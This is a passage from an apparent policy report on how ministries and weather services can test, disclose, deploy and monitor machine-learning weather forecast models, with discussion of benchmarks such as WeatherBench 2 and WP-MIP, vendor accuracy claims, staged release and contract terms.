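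A skill claim must state how many days it excludes and why. Van Velthoven and colleagues left out the first ten days of January 2022 because Google's archive lacked the December forecasts they needed. That exclusion is harmless, but a seller could also leave out ten days on which its model forecast poorly, and readers could not tell the difference without the explanation.

A skill claim must disclose how the input data were prepared, as well as how the output was post-processed. *Setting the Standard* (Furtado, Molina and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same model can produce different predictions when the data are prepared differently. The paper covers forecasts from a few weeks to many years ahead, and its recommendations include how to calculate departures from normal and how to handle long-term trends.

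It also helps to know when the testers made these choices. In an air-pollution study, *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), the researchers wrote down their test plan and decision thresholds before selecting the final test data, then ran the test once. They kept the dated plan themselves and acknowledge that this doesn't replace independent verification. An agency could get more protection by filing its plan with someone else.

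### Published checklists

A panel of 19 researchers from several fields agreed on the 32 items in REFORMS, a checklist for science that relies on machine learning. The items include the data and code, the split between training and test data, possible leakage, the baselines, the uncertainty, the excluded samples and every score used. The checklist has no item for starting conditions, lead times or who ran the test, and it doesn't specifically require calibration or false alarms.

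Kapoor and colleagues exclude "predictive analytics", meaning predictions that an organisation makes for practical use, from the scope of their checklist, so it was not designed for forecasting products. They do so partly because it is often easy to see whether such predictions come true, which they consider a better test than a checklist. That test is possible only if somebody kept the forecasts. It works well for tomorrow's temperature, but a ministry would have to wait ten years to see ten monsoon onsets.

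Some evidence suggests that checklists change what researchers publish. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half the papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 came with code and data. The next year the conference introduced a checklist, and the share rose to over 75%, though other changes may have contributed. Publishing data with a paper is much more reliable than promising to share it later. When researchers asked for the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share it on request, they received none for 1,669 of them.

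Most of the misleading weather claims described so far involve true numbers with missing context, which a completed checklist would supply. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) rightly objects that a checklist verifies what researchers intended to do rather than what they did, since someone who invented the results can fill it in as easily as anyone else.

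Guidance from meteorological bodies covers parts of the problem. The American Meteorological Society's journals have an AI policy, but it concerns the use of AI tools in writing papers, according to Broccoli's *Policies for Use of AI in Publications of the American Meteorological Society*. The World Meteorological Organization has guidelines for water managers on verifying river forecasts, according to Smart Water Magazine.

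The questionnaire that ECMWF gives to entrants in its AI Weather Quest is closer to what a buyer needs. Entrants describe their starting conditions, training data, checks and known limitations, and ECMWF publishes the answers. WindBorne, a US company, disclosed on ECMWF's *WindBorne* page that its model starts from ECMWF's ensemble analysis, and that it had run the model to 32 days, "much longer than we expect it to be well-behaved". But it listed its training datasets without their years. This doesn't matter in the contest, because all the forecasts are for the future, but a buyer testing the model on past seasons would have to ask which ones it had not been trained on.

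### What access allows

A full description is of limited use if outsiders can't get the forecasts. The clearest case is FuXi-S2S, whose code and weights (the fitted numbers inside the network) were not public. As a result, Masiwal and colleagues had only three clean seasons on which to test it. With the weights, they could have run the model for 2022–2024 themselves and tested it on six.

Open weights don't help much if the model needs too much computing power to run. GenCast's weights are public, but the computing power it needs limited Masiwal and colleagues to 20 years of hindcasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead tested GenCast-mini, a smaller version on a coarser grid, and warn against applying its results to the full model. A developer could solve this problem by running the hindcasts once and publishing them.

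Outsiders can check a skill claim from published forecasts without running the model. Google released WeatherNext 2's forecasts for 2022, and Van Velthoven et al. and Wessel et al. each used them to test its skill on record heat. But testers who have only an archive are limited to the dates and variables the developer chose to release, and they have to trust the developer about which dates the model was trained on.

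The most useful archive stores each forecast when it is issued. This rules out leakage and preserves what users received, including late runs and forecasts from versions that the supplier has since replaced. Researchers can also use the archive later to answer new questions. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert and colleagues applied a new score to stored forecasts for 2020 without rerunning any of the models. Van Velthoven and colleagues ask developers to store every ensemble member, because storing only averages would lose the probabilities.

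A company that sells forecasts can create a record of them without giving them away. On the day of issue, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the forecast has lost its commercial value, the company releases the file, and anyone can recalculate the code and compare it with the published one. The company could still cheat by publishing hashes for five different forecasts and releasing only the best, so it has to declare in advance how many forecasts it will hash and then release them all.

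### Shared test suites

A shared test suite fixes many of the choices on the list, so that different models can be tested in the same way. The best known, *WeatherBench 2*, supplies data, code and a public website for comparing global forecasts up to 14 days ahead. It mainly compares models with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and mostly uses ERA5 or ECMWF's analyses as the truth. Developers can now use WeatherBench-X, a more flexible successor to its scoring code.

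WeatherBench 2 also includes a climatology based on 1990–2019, which Google Research does not correct for climate change. The middle of that period is about 2005, so this baseline tends to be too cold for recent years and a little too easy to beat on temperature. More importantly, a model can do well on global averages and still be poor for the rain, place or event a user cares about.

*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts on particular events from 2020–2024. It covers heatwaves, severe freezes, outbreaks of severe storms, tropical cyclones, and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that can bring floods. Where possible, it checks forecasts against weather station readings, storm reports and observed cyclone tracks. The scores reflect the harm each hazard does. For heatwaves, they include the error in the warmest night's temperature,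 because people are more likely to die when they can't cool down.

The suite also includes ordinary days, so that a model can't score well just by overpredicting severe weather. On days with few storm reports, the learned models generally did overpredict it, which tests on outbreaks alone would not have shown.

Its results for the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest show why a list of training dates matters. AIFS was the only learned model that beat HRES on the peak temperature at every lead time, and no learned model beat HRES on the overnight lows. But ECMWF trained version 1.0 of AIFS on data up to 2022. If that was the version in the test, its training data included the heatwave. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that some recent models train on the whole of ERA5, and want developers to leave these five years out of training.

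A good result on Extreme Weather Bench leaves several other questions open:

- It says nothing about stated probabilities, because the first release scores only deterministic forecasts.
- All 98 cyclones in the suite reached land, and there are no ordinary days to go with them, so it can't expose a model that predicts storms that never form.
- The storm reports come only from the United States, Canada and Australia.
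- It doesn't score rainfall amounts, droughts or the start of a rainy season, which are what most farm agencies need.

Newer suites fill other gaps. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests models under operational conditions, and *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) tests whether models reproduce the physical structure of extreme events. An agency that needs a test for its own crop or river will probably still have to build one, as Masiwal and colleagues did, but it can reuse much of the code.

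### Google's claim about rain

Google's developer page claims that WeatherNext 3 achieves "up to 50% reduction in Brier score and CRPS" for precipitation compared with physics-based forecasts. The verification reference is global data from IMERG, the satellite rain product. The claim therefore specifies the model, variable, area, scores and verification reference, which is more than many vendors provide.

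The claim leaves out the lead time, the amount of rain, the test period and the uncertainty. The page names ECMWF's two operational systems as its usual comparison, but doesn't mention whether anyone had corrected their rain forecasts before the comparison. "Up to" makes these gaps more serious. If the reduction were 50% for light rain tomorrow and 5% for heavy rain next week, the claim would still be true, but a flood agency that needed forecasts of next week's heavy rain would get only the 5% reduction.

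The choice of IMERG also favours WeatherNext 3, because Google trained the model on IMERG, among other observations. Some of the improvement may come from matching IMERG's errors, as with the East African corrections described earlier, though training on observed rain is a sensible response to ERA5's faults. The page links to a paper by Rasp and colleagues that describes the tests in more detail. But a ministry should ask for the same comparison against rain gauges that Google did not use in training, with the physics-based forecast corrected first.

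Google calls WeatherNext 3 "the most advanced and accurate global weather model to date", citing as independent evidence Operational WeatherBench, a live comparison run by a company called Brightband. Live scores are the right kind of evidence, but the page gives no variable, period or margin for this result, and the model is new, so its live record is short. Brightband is separate from Google, but it is also in the forecasting business, so a buyer should ask whether the two have commercial ties.

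Outsiders can more easily check an older Google claim, made on the same page, that WeatherNext 2 improves on its predecessor by around 10–20%. In Wessel and colleagues' test of three-day temperature forecasts, WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's raw ensemble by 25% and its predecessor beat it by 17%, so WeatherNext 2 improved on its predecessor by 1 − 0.75/0.83, or about 10%. This is at the bottom of Google's range, but it supports the claim for this variable and lead time.

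### Who is the most accurate?

Several companies advertise themselves as the most accurate forecaster, and their claims can all be true when they cover different places or periods. The Weather Company (2025) bases its claim on global results for 2021–2024 from ForecastWatch, a firm that collects and scores other companies' forecasts. ForecastWatch's *Microsoft* (2026) page, which covers a different period, names Microsoft the most accurate for consumer forecasts in the United States, one to seven days ahead.

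ForecastWatch (2026) gives separate awards by market, region, measure and lead time. This helps buyers find the result they need, but it also lets many companies win an award. AccuWeather (2025) calls itself "proven most accurate" based on a 38-year comparison with the US National Weather Service. AccuWeather ran the comparison itself, and beating one competitor can't establish that a company is better than all the others.

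### Testing a secret model

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep a model private. Training is expensive, and a competitor who obtained the weights could run or adapt the model at little cost. Companies sell their live forecasts, so publishing them all would leave less to sell. Some training data may also be under licences that forbid sharing.

None of this prevents someone else from measuring the forecasts' skill. In many fields, a third party can test a secret model on data withheld from its developer. This is harder with weather, because ERA5 is public and a private model may have trained on any past year. Unpublished rain gauge readings would be a good check of local accuracy, but the model might still have learned that year's weather from ERA5. Only a test on future weather is certain to use weather the model hasn't seen.

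A third-party test could therefore work like this:

1. Before the season, the supplier and the tester agree on every item in the disclosure list, including the baseline and the scores.
2. The supplier sends its forecasts to the tester on a fixed schedule, or installs the model on the tester's computers without revealing the weights.
3. The tester scores them against observations that include gauges unavailable to the supplier.
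4. The tester publishes all the results, and the supplier has no right to withhold bad ones.

In *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024) recommend that a trusted independent party regularly compare learned and physics-based models, though their main concern is climate. Bröcker and colleagues suggest reports like those that consumer groups publish, with professional societies checking both public and private models.

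Public benchmarks are hard to fund, since Bröcker and colleagues see no obvious economic incentive for companies to create them. If suppliers pay, a tester who publishes harsh results may lose customers. A group of buyers could share the cost instead, because several ministries often need to know the same thing about the same model. The result would apply only to the version the supplier entered, so the supplier would also have to report any change to the model during the season.

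## Checks by weather services and buyers before and after deployment

A test protects users only if someone can act on a bad result. No international body can keep a poor weather model off the market. A forecasting centre decides which of its own models to put into operation, a national weather service decides which models its official forecasts rely on, and a ministry decides what to send to farmers. When a ministry buys forecasts directly from a company, it may be the only organisation that can stop poor ones from reaching the public.

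### The World Meteorological Organization's shared test

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is the UN agency that sets common rules for national weather services. In October 2025, more than 200 experts met in Montreal to discuss how to evaluate learned models before weather services adopt them. According to WMO, the workshop led to a plan to test learned and physics-based models in the same way, through the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP).

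*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and its first results. Weather centres submit sets of 122 ten-day forecasts, one starting every third day of 2024, on a common grid. By July 2026, 11 institutions had contributed 42 sets of forecasts from learned, physics-based and hybrid models. The project accepts new sets but doesn't allow changes to old ones. It uses analyses from five centres as references, because a centre's own analysis tends to favour its own model.

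Centres can submit forecasts started from their own analyses, forecasts started from ECMWF's, or both. This helps separate the quality of a model from the quality of its starting data. For example, Germany's physics-based model had larger temperature errors than ECMWF's when each started from its own analysis, but matched it when both started from ECMWF's. If a buyer compares two models with different starting data, any difference in their performance may come from the data rather than the models.

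The project chose 2024 to avoid overlap between training and test data, because many learned models had trained on data up to 2022, with some fine-tuning on later years. Avoiding overlap will get harder. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect updated models to have trained on 2024 data, and say the project may then need a different design. NOAA has already fine-tuned the latest version of AIGFS on four years of its own analyses, but didn't name the years in its public notice.

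The first results show why average error alone is a poor test of a model. China's learned model had the lowest error after day seven for temperature at an altitude of about 5.5 km, but it achieved this by smoothing its forecasts. By day ten, its winds were too weak even in weather patterns about 8,000 km across. The other learned models also made weather features too weak, mostly those smaller than about 2,000 km. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues treat good average scores as necessary but not sufficient.

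WMO's plan emphasises Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions, which global tests often neglect. So far, none of the 11 contributing institutions is in Africa or South Asia, though the paper's authors include researchers from India and South Africa. The first results are global averages of upper-air temperature and wind. Regional studies and a satellite rain product are to follow, but ministries in countries with few gauges will still face rain records that disagree. The archive contains no ensembles, so it can't be used to check whether stated probabilities are right.

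### Whether any standard binds anyone

WMO already has verification standards as part of the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System (WIPPS), a network of centres that supply forecasts to all member countries. The system's manual is part of WMO's technical regulations, and designated centres agree to provide certain products. According to *Verification of AI-models in Operational Centers*, the organisers of the Montreal workshop planned to use its findings in a revision of these standards.

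That revision has not yet produced a published standard for learned models. WMO says its Executive Council decided in June 2025 to develop technical guidelines on using such models. The summary of the Council's June 2026 meeting that WMO (2026) sent to foreign ministries lists no verification standard for them among the outcomes. WMO is also short of money and has sorted its work for 2026–2027 into core, reduced and deferred activities. The Council next meets in March 2027, and the World Meteorological Congress, in which all members take part, meets in June 2027. For now, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe best-practice guidance as a goal of their project.

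Even a finished standard would have limited force. WMO's founding convention requires member countries to do their utmost to carry out the Congress's decisions, but a country that finds a technical requirement impracticable can explain why and not follow it. A company that sells forecasts to a ministry is not a member, so this duty does not apply to it. Jean and colleagues want to let companies contribute to WIPPS, on the principle that forecasts, like observations, should be of "known quality", but how companies would join is still undecided.

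The World Meteorological Congress approved new regulations on early warnings in October 2025. WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025) describes them as supporting national weather services' role in issuing warnings, and calls on countries to write that role into law. These measures affect who may warn the public but don't set a minimum accuracy. A separate resolution recognises that AI still has trouble with local severe weather and rivers, and calls for testing before operational use.

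### How ECMWF introduced its learned models

ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day from October 2023 and declared it operational in February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. Users therefore had about 16 months to examine live forecasts before the model became operational.

Version 2 of ECMWF's machine-learning model ran in parallel with version 1 for four weeks before replacing it on 12 May 2026. The physics-based upgrade on the same day had a parallel run of almost 12 weeks. ECMWF told users to test the new data but barred them from using it in live services. Its instructions mostly concern file names and data feeds, and do not set a minimum standard for accuracy.

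A ministry that uses such a parallel run to check accuracy can face several problems. ECMWF deletes the test files from its delivery system after five days, so users have to save them as they arrive. The files can also arrive up to two days late, so they can't be used to check whether forecasts will arrive on time. Four weeks in April and May contain almost none of India's monsoon, so an agency that needs monsoon forecasts would have to test the new version on hindcasts as well.

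ECMWF also publishes the faults it knows about. *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* lists overly smooth maps, winds that are too weak around cyclones, and traces of rain over the Sahara on days when rain looks impossible. For the ensemble, *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists unphysical patterns over high ground, particularly after day ten.

A global score can miss local faults. The first operational version of AIFS Single sometimes predicted rain day after day under clear skies at certain points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. ECMWF traced it to a false link between soil moisture and rain, which the model had learned because training gave soil moisture too much weight. Cutting that weight by a factor of 100 removed the fault, and the model's overall skill stayed about the same.

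A farmer at one of those points could repeatedly have seen heavy rain in the forecast and none in the field. But 25 mm at one point adds only 0.4 mm to the average for a 2° by 2° cell, which contains 64 points of a 0.25° grid. An agency that issues forecasts for individual villages should therefore check the regional score and also check each point for forecast rain that never stops.

### NOAA's launch and the forecasters' judgement

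NOAA put its learned models into operation in December 2025 with a known weakness: one of them, AIGFS, forecast hurricane intensity poorly. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) had reported this two months earlier in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. The hybrid ensemble, which pools learned and physics-based forecasts, did better than either of its parts on most measures, but it also forecast hurricane intensity less well than the physics-based ensemble. Wang and colleagues name the scores they used but don't give a threshold that a model had to reach. A fuller review was due a few weeks later.

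The launch announcement, reprinted in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, disclosed the intensity problem and said later versions would address it. Launching with a disclosed fault was defensible because the physics-based models stayed in service, so forecasters could still use them for intensity. A ministry that had replaced its old forecast with AIGFS alone would have had no other model to use for intensity.

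Forecasters can catch errors that automatic checks miss, but their judgement needs testing too. McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* describes a spring 2024 experiment in which forecasters and researchers rated week-ahead maps from three early learned models and the US physics-based model. They rated the physics-based model best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast best on 4. They chose the physics-based model more often than it ranked best on objective scores, probably because its maps had more realistic detail. The learned models are now out of date, but experts may still prefer a forecast that looks more like real weather to one that is more accurate.

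McGovern also reports, from interviews and surveys of US forecasters, that they come to trust a new product by learning about it, then examining it away from live work, and finally watching it in real time. ECMWF now trains forecasters directly. *An AIFS guide for operational forecasters* (Haiden, November 2025) covers the known faults and test results of ECMWF's machine-learning models.

### A staged release for a ministry

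A ministry or water agency without research staff can adapt these practices by releasing a forecast in stages. The table sets out one way to do this. The sequence as a whole and all the numbers are proposals, and an agency should adjust them to how much harm a wrong forecast would do.

| Stage | What the agency does | Example of a pass mark | If the forecast fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local hindcasts | Has an outside group score past seasons against local gauges | Beats a baseline that includes what users already know, at the lead time they need | Correct it and retest on other years, or reject it | Practice, as in India's onset benchmark |
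| Silent season | Stores every live forecast but sends none out | Arrives on time on 95% of days and does not clearly lose to the baseline | Repair it and run another silent season | Practice at weather centres; a proposal for ministries |
| Limited release | Sends forecasts to a few districts, for decisions that do little harm if wrong | 80% of surveyed users can explain the message correctly | Return to the existing forecast and rewrite the message | Proposal |
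| Wide release | Sends forecasts everywhere that passed the local test | Meets the earlier marks again each season | Switch to the fallback | Practice, but usually without published marks |

The outside group could be a university or another country's weather service. Norway's weather service is working with Malawi's on a machine-learning forecasting system that needs few resources. WMO reports that the system has improved forecasts, but gives no figures. An agency can also ask a company that supplies forecasts for several weeks ahead to enter the AI Weather Quest, which shows how a supplier's model performs live before anyone depends on it. ECMWF (2026) was still inviting new teams before the fourth round opened in May.

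The limited release is the step with the least precedent. India's 2025 onset forecasts went to 38 million farmers in their first season. The forecasts did well, but a failure would have affected all those farmers at once. A limited release makes the other districts wait a season for a forecast that may be good. If the agency chooses the first districts at random, it can at least use that season to compare the decisions of farmers with and without the forecast.

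The agency should write down the pass marks before it sees any results, and name an official who can stop the forecast without asking the supplier. Once the launch date is public, officials will be tempted to accept a forecast that narrowly misses its mark.

A machine-learning forecast needs a fallback that can't fail for the same reason. ECMWF's physics-based forecast is a poor fallback for a model that starts from ECMWF's analysis, because a fault in the analysis would damage both. A forecast based on the historical record is less accurate but needs no live global data.

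### What a silent season can prove

Suppose an agency receives 20 weekly forecasts in a silent season and counts the weeks in which the new forecast scores better than the baseline. It could require at least 14 wins, or only 9. If the weeks are independent, the chances of passing are:

| True chance of beating the baseline in a week | Passes if 14 wins are required | Passes if 9 wins are required |
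|---|---|---|
| 35% (worse than the baseline) | 0.2% | 24% |
| 50% (equally good) | 6% | 75% |
| 65% (better than the baseline) | 42% | 98% |

The strict mark rejects most good forecasts, and the lenient one accepts a quarter of the bad ones. Weather in neighbouring weeks is related, so a real season would separate good forecasts from bad even less well. The evidence for skill therefore has to come mainly from hindcasts over many years. The silent season, with the lenient mark, is better suited to finding faults that hindcasts miss, such as late files, missing inputs or a model version that differs from the one the supplier tested.

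### Checks after release

A forecast that passed every test can still get worse after deployment. The simplest check is a rolling score, such as the average over the last 12 weeks. It should compare the forecast with the fallback, because an unusually difficult season raises the errors of both. ECMWF publishes scorecards that compare its learned and physics-based models. NOAA added public verification pages for its learned models on 17 June 2026, about six months after the models launched, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026).

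An agency that tests the score every week will sometimes get a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Rolling averages overlap, which lowers this figure but leaves it well above 5%. A sensible rule is to investigate after one bad result and switch to the fallback if the problem persists. Some faults justify stopping at once. For example, learned models can produce negative rainfall, which a few lines of code can catch before a message goes out.

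A change to the model or its starting analysis needs a separate check, because a rolling score takes weeks to show the effect. The May 2026 change of analysis made the older AIFS less accurate. For that change, ECMWF tested its new ensemble on January to March 2026, starting from both the old and the new analyses, and published the results. An agency that runs its own copy of a learned model should do the same before it switches to a new analysis.

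Users need notice before a model is upgraded so that they can refit any corrections they have made for its errors. NOAA upgraded AIGFS on 27 July 2026, starting with the run for 8 a.m. Eastern time, but the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) is dated 3:20 that afternoon. Unless an earlier notice went out, users who had fitted a correction to the old version had no time to refit it. For the proposed upgrade to the physics-based model, the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-29* (2026) offered a month for public comments, a decision after reviewing them, and 30 days' notice before the change. That upgrade is much larger, with new ocean and sea-ice components, but retraining a learned model can also change its errors.

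Losing observations can make a forecast less accurate and its score misleading. If balloon launches stop over a region, the analysis there relies more on the model's first guess. If rain gauges stop reporting, the score may improve even though the forecast hasn't. Suppose 80 lowland gauges show an average error of 4 mm and 20 mountain gauges show 9 mm, for an overall average of 5 mm. If the mountain gauges fail, the average falls to 4 mm and the forecast appears 20% better. The agency should track how many stations report each day and calculate its long-term score using only stations that report throughout the period.

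When a supplier finds an error, it should tell users promptly and keep a record of the error. ECMWF made an emergency fix to soil moisture in its physics-based forecasts on 14 May 2025, and later apologised for not telling users sooner. It keeps old entries in its lists of known faults because people using archived forecasts may still need them.

Even careful records can conflict. ECMWF's list dates the correction of the false rain to July 2025, but its developers' paper dates the corrected version to 27 August. NOAA's change log lists a new training loss that improved hurricane intensity under the first version of AIGFS, but the July 2026 notice lists it under version 1.1. Someone scoring archived forecasts could attribute weeks of forecasts to the wrong version. Recording the version number in every forecast file would prevent this.

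### Law, liability and contracts

No general law seems to set a minimum accuracy for weather forecasts, and it can be hard to hold a government liable for a wrong one. In *Brown v. United States*, the families of fishermen who died in a 1980 storm off Massachusetts sued because the weather service had not repaired a broken weather buoy. The trial judge ruled for the families, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1986, holding that US law protects the government from liability for this kind of policy choice. The ruling concerns a government's own forecasts, so it doesn't settle what a company owes a ministry under a contract.

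The European Union's AI Act lists safety components in the supply of water as a high-risk use, but not weather forecasting. Providers of high-risk systems must declare how accurate the systems are and how they measured that accuracy. These rules might cover a machine-learning forecast built into the safety controls of a water network, but probably not the same forecast in a bulletin for farmers.

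In most cases, then, a buyer has to create the duty through the contract. A useful contract would:

- fix the baseline, observations and scores before the season starts;
- give the buyer a copy of every forecast, and the right to publish the results;
- require 30 days' notice of a change to the model or its starting data, with hindcasts from the new version;
- require the supplier to report errors within a set number of days;
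- let the buyer suspend the forecast without a penalty.

These terms are proposals. A contract that links payment to performance should use a proper score. A bonus for every correctly predicted flood, for example, would reward a supplier for predicting floods all the time.

### The cost of running old and new systems together

Hallegatte at the World Bank advises adding new systems quickly and retiring old ones cautiously. This means running both for a time, so that staff can catch errors before they reach users. Hallegatte also wants human experts to stay involved to prevent the obvious mistakes that destroy trust.

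One objection to running two systems is that poor weather services can't afford it. An early project page for WP-MIP, hosted by ECMWF, says that developing and fine-tuning learned models already strains smaller centres. Running two systems also takes staff who can maintain both, compare them and decide what to do when their forecasts differ, and a service with three forecasters on duty may have nobody to spare.

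Adding a learned model takes little computing, but keeping a physics-based model running is expensive. A weather service that takes its forecasts from a global centre doesn't pay for that, and can keep the old forecast by saving the files each day. A service that runs its own regional model has to choose between keeping it running and spending the money on other things, such as rain gauges or forecasters.

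Such a service could run the old model only in the season that matters most, or share the work with its neighbours. It should set an end date and decide which results would justify retiring the old model, so that the overlap doesn't continue by default. During the overlap, it should issue only one official forecast and keep the comparison internal, to avoid adding to the competing forecasts that Hallegatte warns about.
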